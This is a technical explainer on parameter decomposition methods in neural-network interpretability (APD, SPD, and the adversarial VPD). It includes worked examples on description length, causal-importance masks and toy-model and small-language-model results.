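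Counting bits for the strengths is also open to question. In a comment on *attribution based parameter decomposition*, the post that announced the method, one reader doubted that minimising the description length should constrain the components at all, since the receiver has no use for the strengths of the rank-one pieces. The objection is serious because a receiver who already has the components and the input can calculate the strengths, so a list of the components' names would be enough. But the formula favours simple components only because it counts the strengths. Without them, there would be no penalty on rank, and the shortest description would be the undivided network.

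### When two parts become one

Suppose a network has 1,024 components, so naming one takes 10 bits, and each strength takes 8 bits. Two rank-one parts that are always active together take 2 × (10 + 8) = 36 bits as separate components. Merged into one rank-two component, they take 10 + 2 × 8 = 26 bits, because they need only one name.

If the parts are sometimes active separately, merging has a drawback. The merged component takes 26 bits even on inputs that need only one of its parts, which would otherwise take 18. Let the two parts be equally common, and let $q$ be the fraction of one part's inputs on which the other is also active. For every 100 inputs that use the first part, there are $100(2-q)$ inputs that use at least one of the two. Merging therefore saves bits when $26(2-q) < 36$, which means when $q$ is above about 62 percent. In general, the condition is

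$$q > \frac{2\alpha}{\log_2 C + 2\alpha}.$$

| Bits per strength, $\alpha$ | Threshold with 1,024 components | Threshold with about a million components |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 9% |
| 8 | 62% | 44% |
| 32 | 86% | 76% |

So $\alpha$ determines how finely the method divides the network. Braun and colleagues note that at $\alpha = 0$ everything merges back into the original network, and that as $\alpha$ grows without limit, every component has rank one. The threshold also depends on the size of the dictionary. The same two parts, active together half the time, would stay separate among 1,024 components but merge among a million. Bushnaq and colleagues later found rank-one pieces first, then used description length to group them.

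Filan raised the possibility that the minimum description length principle could fix $\alpha$, as it fixes the precision for the bent coin. Sharkey answered that one has to hold some quantities constant, such as the tolerated error, and then minimize the length of the rest of the description. Sharkey expected a range of best trade-offs and was not sure that any single one would be optimal.

APD always merges parts that are active on every input. Filan gave the example of a car, in which the speedometer and the steering wheel both work whenever the car is moving. They are different mechanisms, but describing them as one component requires one fewer name. Sharkey answered that the result depends on which function of the car one wants to explain and which situations one includes. A test on a garage treadmill, where the steering doesn't matter, might separate the two. Sharkey accepted that APD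 would return the original network undivided if the network used all its mechanisms on every input, as small networks trained on modular arithmetic possibly do.

### Unrelated experts and a correction

A decomposition can have the right sum and need only one component per input, and still be wrong. Braun and colleagues imagine a large set of expert networks, each of which performs one of the original network's tasks by a method of its own. The experts become components $P_1$ to $P_{C-1}$, and the last component makes up the difference:

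$$P_C = \theta^* - \sum_{c=1}^{C-1} P_c.$$

The components now sum exactly to the original network's parameters, and each task needs only the appropriate expert. But the components may be unrelated to how the original network works.

The same trick works on a network with a single weight, 3, which triples its input. The components could be 3 (for even numbers), 3 (for odd numbers) and −3 (the correction). They sum to 3, and the first component alone gives the right answer on an even number.

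To exclude such cases, Braun and colleagues require more of a component that counts as unused. It must be possible to remove the unused components partly or wholly, in any combination, without changing the output:

$$f\Big(x \,\Big|\, \sum_c \gamma_c P_c\Big) \approx f(x \mid \theta^*).$$

Here $f(x \mid \theta)$ is the output of a network with weights $\theta$. Each multiplier $\gamma_c$ stays at 1 for a component in use and may take any value from 0 to 1 for the others. The tripling example fails because the supposedly unused components cancel each other out. With an even input, removing both or neither of them leaves a weight of 3, but removing only the correction leaves 6, and removing the odd expert and half the correction leaves 1.5.

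Braun and colleagues' *assumption of parameter linearity* is that a network's real mechanisms satisfy both conditions, at least approximately: they add up to the weights, and the unused ones can be removed in any combination. APD can find the mechanisms only if this is true. The assumption held approximately in their toy networks, and they consider it an open empirical question for larger ones. Theoretical designs for networks that compute in superposition also satisfy it, with an error about as large as the interference noise, though how much that error matters is a separate problem.

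### The training procedure

Nobody can check every combination directly. With 100 unused components there are about $10^{30}$ ways to remove some and keep the rest, even without partial removals. APD instead estimates from gradients which components matter. The gradient of an output lists how fast that output changes as each weight changes. Multiplying each entry by the component's value for that weight, and adding up the results, predicts how much the output would change if the component were removed. The attribution combines these predictions over all $d$ outputs:

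$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_i \frac{\partial f_o(x,\theta^*)}{\partial \theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\Big)^2}.$$

In the tripling network, the gradient is the input $x$, so each of the three components has an attribution of $3|x|$. This correctly indicates that all three are used.

Each training step first runs the original network on a batch of inputs, often 2,048, and calculates the attributions. APD then keeps the components with the largest attributions, an average of $k$ per input, and sets the others to zero. It selects them across the whole batch, so some inputs can have more components than others. It runs the network again with only the selected components and compares the output with the original. Training adjusts the selected components to reduce the difference, which should also raise their attributions on similar inputs. For some networks, Braun and colleagues also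 trained the second run to match some of the original network's internal activations, because a different computation could produce the same output.

A second term in the training objective penalizes the squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components, so the components are trained to reconstruct the weights themselves. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a related method, *Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, which reconstructs the network's gradients instead.

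The last term penalises rank. Rank itself is useless for training, because it jumps between whole numbers and the slightest noise gives a matrix full rank. However, any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces at right angles to one another, and its singular values are the sizes of these pieces. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. Braun and colleagues replace this count with a sum of powers, based on the Schatten norm:

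$$\sum_m |\lambda_m|^p, \qquad 0 < p \le 1,$$

where the $\lambda_m$ are the singular values. With $p = 0.5$, a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 scores 2, while one with values 2 and 0 scores about 1.41, so the penalty favours the matrix of lower rank. In the experiments $p$ was 0.9 or 1. At 1 the two matrices score the same, though the penalty still tends to push small singular values to zero.

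The full objective is

$$L = L_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta\,L_{\text{minimality}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{simplicity}}.$$

$L_{\text{minimality}}$ is now the error in the output when only the selected components are present, rather than a number of bits. The experimenter chooses $k$, the number of active components, so training does not minimise it. The coefficient $\alpha$ is now a setting to adjust rather than the precision of a strength, and it ranged from 0.7 to 20 across the experiments. Braun and colleagues also tried penalising the attributions directly, which is closer to the idealised formula and needs no $k$, but early versions worked less well for reasons they could not identify.

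### Five features in two dimensions

They tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. The toy model of superposition, which researchers at Anthropic devised, has to squeeze its input through a narrow layer and then restore it:

$$\hat{x} = \operatorname{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

In the smallest version, $x$ has five features and the narrow layer has two dimensions. Each feature is present on 5 percent of inputs, with a random strength between 0 and 1. After training, the five columns of $W$ often point to the corners of a regular pentagon, which extends the three-arrow scheme from the first section to five arrows.

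When only one feature is present, the network needs only that feature's column of $W$, because the ReLU and the offsets $b$ remove the interference from the other columns. The natural mechanisms are therefore five rank-one matrices, each containing one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. Standard matrix factorisation cannot produce these five matrices, because it yields no more components than the rank of $W$, which is two.

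The idealised formula also gives the five columns a shorter average description than the undivided matrix, as long as features are rare. At 8 bits per strength, each column in use takes $\log_2 5 + 8$, or 10.3 bits, where the $\log_2 5$ bits identify the column. The undivided matrix takes 16 bits and does not need to be identified. If each feature is present 5 percent of the time, the columns average 2.6 bits per input and the undivided matrix averages 3.6, assuming that an input with no features needs neither. The best decomposition depends on the data as well as the weights, because the undivided matrix would have the shorter description if each feature were present on more than about 22 percent of inputs.

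Braun and colleagues matched each column of $W$ with the most similar column among the learned components. For each pair, they measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, and the ratio of the two columns' lengths.

| Network | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 |

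The matching columns point in almost exactly the right directions, but they are 7 to 11 percent too short. Braun and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between reproducing the output and keeping the components simple. They suspect that each component also learned small amounts of the others to reproduce interference. The Schatten penalty contributes too, since shrinking a matrix lowers the penalty without changing the matrix's rank.

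The five-feature network was also very hard to decompose. APD worked only when the attributions came from the components being trained instead of the original network, a change that did not help elsewhere. For the larger network, $k$ was set to 1, although with 40 features that are each active 5 percent of the time, an input has two active features on average.

### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

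The harder test was a network that computes more functions than it has neurons, which Braun and colleagues call compressed computation. It has 100 inputs, each of which is nonzero 1 percent of the time, with a value between −1 and 1. For each input the network should return

$$y_i = x_i + \operatorname{ReLU}(x_i).$$

A connection around the neurons supplies the $x_i$ part, so the 50 neurons only have to compute 100 ReLU functions. Each neuron could compute one function perfectly, but the other 50 functions would then be left out. The trained network does better overall by spreading each function over several neurons, although its outputs are only approximate. In one example, an input of 1 gives about 1.6 instead of 2. Later researchers have disputed what this network shows about superposition, but it still tests whether APD can separate functions that share neurons.

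APD started with 130 components in case some stopped being used during training. It learned a component for each of the 100 functions, and each component used the same neurons that the original network used for that function. As before, the components were somewhat too weak.

Braun and colleagues then tested parameter linearity by removing half the components at random. The output usually changed little if they kept the components for the functions in use, but the error was much larger if they removed those components. This is stronger evidence than a good result from the selected components alone, because the tripling example would also give that result but would fail when components are removed at random. Still, the test covered only a small sample of the possible combinations and no partial removals.

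The errors from these removals fell into two clusters instead of one because some components also carried part of a second function, so removing them also increased the error whenever that function was in use. This mixing was partly due to $k$. On average one input is nonzero, but Braun and colleagues set $k$ to 1.28 so that a batch would rarely have more active inputs than selected components. The extra selections encouraged APD to spread some functions over several components, and those functions were computed poorly when only one component was allowed. Lowering $k$ to 1 reduced this problem but produced more components that each held two whole functions. Restricting each component to rank one in every layer almost eliminated both problems.

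Another version split the 50 neurons between two layers of 25. Starting from 200 components, APD again found components for the individual functions, with weights in both layers. A method that decomposes one layer at a time could not have found them as single units. But more of the components combined two functions than in the one-layer network.

Braun and colleagues also built a two-layer network by hand that approximates four wavy curves, using ten neurons for each. Separate on-off inputs choose which curves to add up. APD assigned most of the weights to the right curve but put some in the wrong component. Small changes to the settings gave very different results, and Braun and colleagues describe the example they show as cherry-picked.

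In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) applied their next method to the 100-function network, on which APD had given clean results. Both methods split the matrix leading into the neurons into one part per function. APD had also split the matrix leading out of the neurons into about 100 parts, but the new method found a single part of rank 50, needed for every function. Bushnaq et al. believe that APD's split was wrong and attribute it to a poor choice of $k$.

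This correction shows that description length alone is not enough to choose a decomposition. Suppose one input is nonzero and each strength takes 8 bits. If each function has its own component, with rank one on either side of the neurons, the idealised formula gives about 23 bits. If the outgoing matrix is a single part of rank 50, it gives about 421 bits. The first decomposition has a far shorter description, but its own authors now reject it. Only the requirement that unused parts can be removed in any combination could rule it out, and APD never tests that requirement during training.

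### Sensitivity and cost

Braun and colleagues often needed extensive tuning to get these results, which depended strongly on $k$ and the coefficients in the objective. Sharkey told Filan that they chose $k$ by searching for values that gave the known mechanisms. The experiments therefore show that the objective can lead to a good decomposition, but not that someone could recognise one in a network whose mechanisms are unknown. Filan also worried, as did Sharkey, that the experiments tested how features are represented more than computation, because the right answer in each case came from knowing what the inputs and outputs should be. One test they discussed was inserting a fixed linear map into the middle of the toy model of superposition. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey report that APD failed to find the correct mechanisms in such a network.

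APD's use of gradient attributions is another weakness, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while ablation removes a component completely. If an attention layer puts nearly all its weight on one word, slightly weakening the component responsible changes almost nothing, so that component's attribution is close to zero. Removing it, however, could shift the layer's attention to other words and change the output completely. APD would therefore be likely to leave out a component that the network needs.

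The method also needs too much memory and computation for large networks. Every component has an entry for every weight, so splitting a network with 67 million weights into 10,000 components would require storing 670 billion numbers. The attributions also need a separate gradient calculation for each output, and a language model such as GPT-2 has 50,257 outputs, one for each token in its vocabulary. Braun and colleagues suggest that random sampling could reduce this to a single calculation, and that limiting components to low ranks or a few layers would save memory.

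Even if the method needed less compute, its measure of simplicity would still depend on how the network is laid out. The formula adds up ranks layer by layer, so a computation that adds one to the total when it sits in a single layer adds three when the network spreads it over three layers, even if the two versions do essentially the same thing. Braun and colleagues would prefer a measure that ignores the layers. They speculate that it could be a variant of the local learning coefficient, which Urdshals and colleagues related to how coarsely one can round a network's weights.

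## Stochastic parameter decomposition

In June 2025, five months after APD appeared, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published a successor, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD). Like APD, it splits a network's weights into parts so that each input needs only a few of them. But SPD stores small pieces of single matrices, whereas every APD component was as large as the whole network. It also learns to predict which pieces an input needs, so nobody has to choose $k$. It tests whether a piece matters by removing it, instead of relying on gradients as APD did.

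### Subcomponents and causal importance

SPD writes each weight matrix $W^l$ as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents:

$$W^l \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c^l\,(V_c^l)^\top.$$

Here $V_c^l$ is a detector, and its reading scales the column vector $U_c^l$. $C$ can be larger than the rank of the matrix, to allow for superposition. A subcomponent of a 768-by-3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers, so ten thousand of them take about 38 million, compared with the 670 billion calculated earlier for ten thousand APD components.

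Each subcomponent has a causal importance $g$ for each input, a number from 0 to 1. If $g$ is 0, removing some or all of the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged. If $g$ is 0.95, up to 5 percent of it can be removed, and if $g$ is 1, it has to stay intact. Measuring these values directly would require trying every combination of removals, so SPD trains a tiny separate network for each subcomponent to predict them. In most of the toy experiments, this network had 16 neurons, and its only input was the reading of the subcomponent's own detector.

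### One training step

A training step first runs the original network on a batch of inputs and records the outputs and activations. The predictors turn the activations into causal importances. SPD then draws a random number $r_c$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and calculates a mask:

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c.$$

The mask is a random value between $g_c$ and 1. SPD multiplies each subcomponent by its mask, adds the results to get a new weight matrix, and runs the network again with the new matrices. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the predictors together to reduce

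$$L = L_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta_1 L_{\text{output}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{layerwise}} + \beta_3 \sum_{l}\sum_{c} |g_c^l|^p.$$

The first term is the same as in APD and keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights. $L_{\text{output}}$ measures how far the masked network's output is from the original network's output. $L_{\text{layerwise}}$ does the same with only one matrix masked at a time, because masking all of them at once gives a noisy signal. The last term penalises causal importance. Without it, the predictors could give every subcomponent an importance of 1, and SPD would never remove anything.

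For example, a matrix with the single row (2 1 5) can be split into three subcomponents. For the input (1, 0.4, 0), the original matrix outputs 2.4.

| Subcomponent | Contribution | Importance $g$ | Random $r$ | Mask | Masked contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2 0 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 2 |
| (0 1 0) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| (0 0 5) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The masked output is 2.32, which gives a squared error of 0.0064. The smallest toy network uses $p = 1$ and $\beta_3 = 0.003$, so the importance penalty is 0.003 × 1.5, or 0.0045.

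The third subcomponent contributes nothing on this input, so its mask makes no difference and an importance of 0 is correct. The second contributes, so any mask below 1 causes an error. Averaged over the random masks, its squared error is $0.16(1-g)^2/3$. If this error and the penalty are the only loss terms, the importance settles at about 0.97. It would settle at about 0.53 with $\beta_3 = 0.05$, and at zero with $\beta_3$ above about 0.107. At zero, the subcomponent would count as unused even though the output depends on it. Whether a small contribution counts as part of the computation therefore depends on how much error one accepts.

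### Why the masks are random

A false decomposition could pass a simpler test that removes all the unimportant subcomponents completely and checks the output once. The explainer *making sense of parameter space decomposition* gives the example of a layer that returns its two-dimensional input unchanged. The correct decomposition has two subcomponents, one for each axis, and an input that lies between the axes needs both. A false decomposition could have several subcomponents arranged in a circle, with the predictors selecting whichever one points along the input, so that each input would need only one. Filler subcomponents that the predictors never select could make the whole set sum to the original weights.

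Suppose there are four such pieces, at 45-degree intervals. Together they return twice the input, so two filler pieces, one for each axis, have to subtract the input once. On the input (1, 0), the piece along the first axis gives the correct output alone, and so do all six pieces together. But if the masks keep only that piece and the 45-degree piece, the output is (1.5, 0.5). Averaged over all random masks, the squared error is 1/6, for an input whose squared length is 1. The correct decomposition has no error on this input, because the piece for the second axis contributes nothing.

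In the false decomposition, the predictors perform part of the layer's computation by choosing a suitable piece for each direction. Random masks prevent this, because the output must stay the same even when other pieces are partly present. According to the explainer, the predictors can therefore be arbitrarily complex. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey point out that this isn't true of the encoders in sparse autoencoders. If finding a feature takes a very complicated encoder, it is doubtful whether the network itself represents that feature.

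Random masks still test only a sample of the possible combinations and rarely come close to the worst one. Suppose 100 unused subcomponents each shift the output by 0.01, half of them upward and half downward. With random masks, the shifts mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.03. Keeping only the upward ones would shift the output by 0.5. The next version of the method therefore added masks chosen to make the error as large as possible.

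### Results on the toy networks

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested SPD on the same toy networks as APD and on some harder ones. For the toy model of superposition, the correct answer was again one rank-one matrix for each column of $W$. The table compares the learned columns with the true ones. The last two networks have an extra identity matrix in the middle, which returns its input unchanged.

| Network | Cosine similarity, APD | Cosine similarity, SPD | Length ratio, APD | Length ratio, SPD |
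|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, with identity | failed | 1.000 | failed | 0.992 |
| 40 features, with identity | failed | 1.000 | failed | 1.031 |

SPD's columns have almost the right length because SPD, unlike APD, has no penalty on singular values that would shrink them. It penalises only the importances. If an importance falls to 0.95, the masks may remove up to 5 percent of the subcomponent, but nothing makes its weights smaller.

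SPD also needed less tuning. For the smallest network, it started with 20 subcomponents. Five of them each learned one column, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. Different random starts gave the same result.

The identity matrix is a test of Braun and colleagues' claim that parameter decomposition would not split a linear map needlessly. SPD used only as many subcomponents as the rank of the matrix, which is two in the small network. Many other pairs of rank-one matrices would have the same sum, but both subcomponents are used on every input, so they are easy to recognise as one mechanism.

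The importance penalty also discourages this kind of splitting. With a squared penalty, a sparse autoencoder could replace one feature at strength 1 with two copies at strength ½ and halve the penalty. If SPD split a subcomponent into two halves, both would be needed whenever the original was, each with an importance of 1, so the penalty would double.

In the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, SPD split the incoming weight matrix into 100 subcomponents, each of which used the neurons in almost the same proportions as the original network did for one function. However, SPD had exactly 100 subcomponents available for that matrix, so the experiment does not show that it can find the right number by itself.

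Deeper versions of the network provide better evidence. When the neurons were spread over two layers, SPD started with 400 subcomponents per matrix and still found one for each function in each incoming matrix. It did the same for 102 functions spread over three layers, starting with 500 per matrix, whereas APD had struggled with more than two layers.

SPD does not connect the pieces of a function that lie in different layers. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey could match these pieces easily because they already knew the functions. The results for the deeper networks also depended on the random start. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' effects were consistently a little too large, and the researchers did not understand why.

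### Setting the importance penalty

The experimenter now chooses $\beta_3$, the weight of the importance penalty, instead of $k$. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey found the results much less sensitive to the choice of $\beta_3$ than to the choice of $k$. They expect that in the ideal case of exact arithmetic, no sampling noise and no interference from unused mechanisms, even the tiniest positive value would make the correct decomposition the best solution.

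In the 100-function network, however, the value of $\beta_3$ did matter. If it was too low, each input used many subcomponents of the incoming matrix, and if it was too high, the outgoing matrix split into about 100 pieces, roughly one per function. Only values in between gave the single block of rank 50 that Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey consider correct.

This is awkward because APD had produced much the same split, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey had not known beforehand which answer was right. They reject the split mainly because it came with importances well below 1 and a large output error. They also say that a single block better fits theoretical work on computation in superposition, though that work was unpublished at the time.

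Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) trace much of the splitting to small negative masks, which SPD's predictors allowed. The predictors used a function with a slight slope below 0, because training can't revive a subcomponent whose importance has reached 0 if the function is flat there. A negative mask goes beyond removing a subcomponent and subtracts some of its effect from the output. They found that such masks made training unstable, so they stopped the masks from going below 0 and kept the slope only for calculating the training signal. With this change, the splitting at high penalties largely disappeared.

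The correction supports the single block and suggests that SPD is less sensitive than it first seemed. But the importance penalty was still among the settings that needed the most tuning in their later work.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey suggest checks on the penalty for networks whose mechanisms are unknown. The output error should be no larger than interference could plausibly cause, and most inputs should have at least some importances of 1. One could also insert a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix, into a language model and see whether SPD recovers it as a single block.

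### The effect on description length

Since every SPD subcomponent has rank one, each active one takes the same $\log_2 C + \alpha$ bits under APD's idealised formula. With a fixed number of subcomponents, the shortest description of an input is the one that uses the fewest, whatever the value of $\alpha$. SPD can therefore drop the simplicity term from its training objective. The importance penalty is a proxy for the number of active subcomponents, and it works well when the importances are close to 0 or 1.

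However, this leaves out the saving from grouping subcomponents that always work together. When one input of the 100-function network is nonzero, SPD uses 51 of the 150 subcomponents, one incoming and all 50 outgoing. At 8 bits per strength, each takes 15.2 bits, for a total of 777. If the 50 outgoing subcomponents form one component, they share one name, and the total falls to the 421 bits calculated earlier for a block of rank 50. Before grouping, SPD therefore overstates the length of any mechanism with several subcomponents, whether they are in one matrix or spread over several layers.

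Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey left the grouping of subcomponents for later work because the right groups were obvious in the toy networks. In other networks, the grouping would again depend on $\alpha$, so SPD only postpones the choice of $\alpha$. Like APD, it does not count the bits needed to describe the dictionary.

### A gradient-based alternative

Two months before SPD, *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) kept gradients but dropped the requirement that the parts sum to the weights.

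The method pairs each input with another chosen at random, measures how much the network's two outputs differ, and calculates the gradient of that difference with respect to the network's weights. It then trains a set of low-rank directions so that a few of them can approximately reconstruct each gradient. In the experiments, the method kept the largest 10 percent of the directions' coefficients across each batch.

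On the five-feature toy model of superposition, the method found one direction for each feature, with a reconstruction error of 19 percent. On a network that computes weighted sums of ten inputs, the error was 6.4 percent, and the directions gave good estimates of the weights in those sums, with an $r^2$ of 0.92. On a deeper network that squares each of its five inputs, the error was 32 percent, partly because the 10 percent limit allowed less than one direction per input.

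Chrisman and colleagues also tried their method on one attention block of an 8-million-parameter language model trained on simple children's stories. With 100 directions, the error was 40 percent. One direction mostly affected the prediction after "Once upon", and another mostly affected the prediction after "Thank". They picked the clearest examples to discuss but judged that most of the 100 directions were interpretable.

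In the toy networks, even fairly large steps along a direction mainly affected the relevant inputs, but Chrisman and colleagues doubt that gradients are this reliable for every mechanism.

The directions are also hard to use for counting bits. A direction describes how the output would change if the weights moved along it, but its size and sign are arbitrary. It is therefore not part of the existing weights, and a full list of directions would not be enough to rebuild the network.

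### First applications to transformers

SPD's original predictors were too simple for language models. In the phrase "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", a predictor that uses only one detector's reading may give both occurrences of "bank" the same importance, though the second matters more for what follows "manager". In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs Smith added a small attention layer so that the predictors could use the surrounding words.

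They first tested SPD on a toy transformer with two attention layers. Each input was a sequence of 64 tokens in which a special token occurred twice, once at a random position and once at the end. The network had to predict the token that followed the first occurrence. A network can solve this with an induction head, in which the first layer marks the token after the special one and the second layer copies that token to the end.

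In an attention layer, the query and key matrices determine which positions to take information from, and the value matrix determines what information to take. SPD started with 100 subcomponents per matrix. It used only one for each matrix except the second layer's value matrix, for which it used 11, about five at a time. Christensen and Riggs Smith think this matrix needs more because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

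These results match the expected two steps, and the decomposed network gave almost the same outputs as the original. But the attention pattern in the first layer differed noticeably, with a divergence of 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second. The training objective depended only on the final output, so the intermediate steps did not have to match closely.

They then applied SPD to GPT-2 small, using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Because two sentences leave most of the network unused, training could turn the spare subcomponents into a new shortcut to the right answers. To discourage this, they replaced only a random selection of the decomposed layers at each step, so a shortcut could not rely on the other layers also being replaced.

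SPD used 96 subcomponents for the two sentences. Christensen and Riggs Smith describe this as a 99 percent reduction from the whole model, although Bushnaq and colleagues say that the work decomposed only a single layer. Two subcomponents in the first layer were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name, and one only on "Woods". Suppressing the directions of these subcomponents in the original model made it much less likely to give the correct sport, but had little effect on other facts in a set of 100. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

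This is good evidence that the directions help connect each athlete to a sport. It is weaker evidence for the decomposition as a whole, because training tested the unused subcomponents on only two sentences. Many of those subcomponents could matter on other text.

The count of 96 may also leave out some computation. If SPD removes every query and key subcomponent from an attention layer, the layer still attends equally to every available position. This uniform attention may contribute to the answer without adding to the count. Christensen and Riggs Smith therefore did not compare the size of their result with those from pruning methods.

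Later work has moved to larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) trained parameter decompositions of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-3-8b on 2 billion tokens of text, and used a transformer to predict the causal importances.

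## Adversarial parameter decomposition of a language model

SPD's random masks show how much damage it does, on average, to remove unimportant subcomponents. Mechanistic faithfulness requires more, because no combination of removals may do much damage. In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which also trains against the most damaging masks it can find. They applied it to every attention and MLP matrix of a small language model. (MLP layers alternate with attention layers. They contain the neurons and process each position in the text separately.)

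### Searching for harmful masks

The gap between average and worst damage grows with the number of subcomponents. In the earlier example with 100 unused subcomponents, the worst combination caused an error about 17 times as large as random masks typically do. With 10,000, it would be 173 times as large. A problem that is hard to notice in a toy network can therefore become serious in a language model. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without adversarial masks, they could find combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that made the model's predictions worse than random.

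VPD finds such combinations by gradient ascent. Each mask still has the form $g + (1-g)\,r$, where $g$ is the subcomponent's causal importance, but $r$ is now optimized instead of sampled at random. The procedure runs the masked network, calculates how the output error would change with each $r$, and moves each $r$ slightly in the direction that increases the error, clipping it to the range from 0 to 1. After a few steps, training adjusts the subcomponents and the predicted importances to reduce the error under the resulting masks. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always has a mask of 1, so the search can change the masks only of subcomponents whose predicted importance is below 1.

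Suppose three subcomponents marked as unimportant contribute 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 to an output. These contributions sum to zero, so removing all three leaves the output unchanged. If the search starts with $r$ at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the error is 0.03. Raising the first value or lowering the other two increases the error, so the search ends at 1, 0 and 0, with an error of 0.3. To avoid this error, training has to mark some of the three as important or change what they contain.

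An unrestricted search would be too strict a test. Unused mechanisms interfere slightly with the output, and the search could keep only the subcomponents whose interference happens to make the output worse on one input. When evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the search use the same $r$ for a subcomponent on every text in a batch. Values tuned to the noise in one text should do little harm to the others, so the search has to find flaws that affect many inputs.

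VPD keeps a separate $r$ for each subcomponent at each position in each of the batch's 64 slots. It carries these values over from one batch to the next and updates them three times per training step, because a new search for every batch would make training too slow. The text in each slot changes with every batch, which makes it hard for the values to fit any one text. Carrying the values over is a heuristic, and training could in principle leave the search stuck at harmless values of $r$. Evaluation therefore always starts a new search and runs it for more steps.

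### The five terms of the objective

| Term | What it penalises | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Output error under the masks from the search | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Output error under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | The total of the causal importances | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Heavy use of the same subcomponent | 0.0001 |
| Delta penalty | The difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents | 10,000,000 |

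Both reconstruction terms measure error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the masked model's predicted probabilities and the original model's, which is zero when the two agree. The random masks keep training from stalling early and from worsening average performance to improve the worst case. At each step, VPD masks only some of the weight matrices, chosen at random. This replaces SPD's separate test of one matrix at a time.

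The importance minimality term raises each importance to a power $p$ before adding them up. Training starts with $p = 2$, which is easier to optimise, and lowers it steadily to 0.4. An importance of 0.1 contributes 0.01 to the sum at the start and 0.40 at the end, when the sum is closer to a count of the subcomponents in use.

The frequency term favors separating unrelated mechanisms, two of which can sometimes fit into one rank-one matrix despite the rank-one limit. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to do one job when its detector gave a positive reading and another when the reading was negative. Splitting such a subcomponent in two does not lower the total importance, because one half or the other is needed whenever the whole was. The frequency term multiplies each use by roughly the logarithm of the number of uses in the batch.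 A subcomponent fully needed at 1,000 positions then adds about 9,970 to the sum, while two that are each needed at 500 add about 8,970 together, so splitting lowers the sum. The logarithm comes from an argument about how precisely one must specify a frequently used subcomponent, though the choice rests largely on trial and error.

The trained subcomponents never sum exactly to the original weights, so VPD puts the remainder of each matrix into a delta component. A delta component can have any rank, so it could hide a lot of computation. It also resembles the correction that made a false decomposition sum to the right weights in Braun and colleagues' example of unrelated experts. To prevent this, VPD fixes the delta component's importance at 0, so the masks can remove any fraction of it on any input. The delta penalty also keeps it small. By the end of training, the sum of the subcomponents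 typically differed from the original weights by about 0.0015 per weight.

The network that predicts the importances has about 540 million weights, judging from its published dimensions, compared with 67 million in the whole language model. SPD's original predictors each took a single number as input, whereas VPD uses one eight-layer transformer that takes in the activations entering all 24 matrices at every position in the text. This transformer is not part of the masked model's computation, but it determines which subcomponents the per-input description includes.

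### Ten thousand live subcomponents

Bushnaq and colleagues trained the language model themselves on part of the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. The model has four layers and 67 million weights, about 28 million of which are outside the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. They used VPD to decompose the 24 matrices in the layers, but not those tables. Training the decomposition took about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model.

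VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 were alive, with an average importance above one in a million. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1 percent, were used at each position in a text. If all 24 matrices have full rank, writing them out exactly would take 18,432 rank-one pieces. VPD allows for more mechanisms than dimensions, but across all 24 matrices there were only about half as many live subcomponents as dimensions.

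The number of live subcomponents varies widely between layers. The first layer has 3,709 and the second only 848, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the second layer's decomposition is partly faulty.

The next table gives the model's loss on new text with the delta components removed and the subcomponents masked in various ways. The last column converts each loss into recovered pretraining compute, the share of its training that the original model had completed when it first reached that loss.

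| Masks | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only importances above 0 kept | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only importances above 0.1 kept | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only importances above 0.5 kept | 3.02 | 8.0% |

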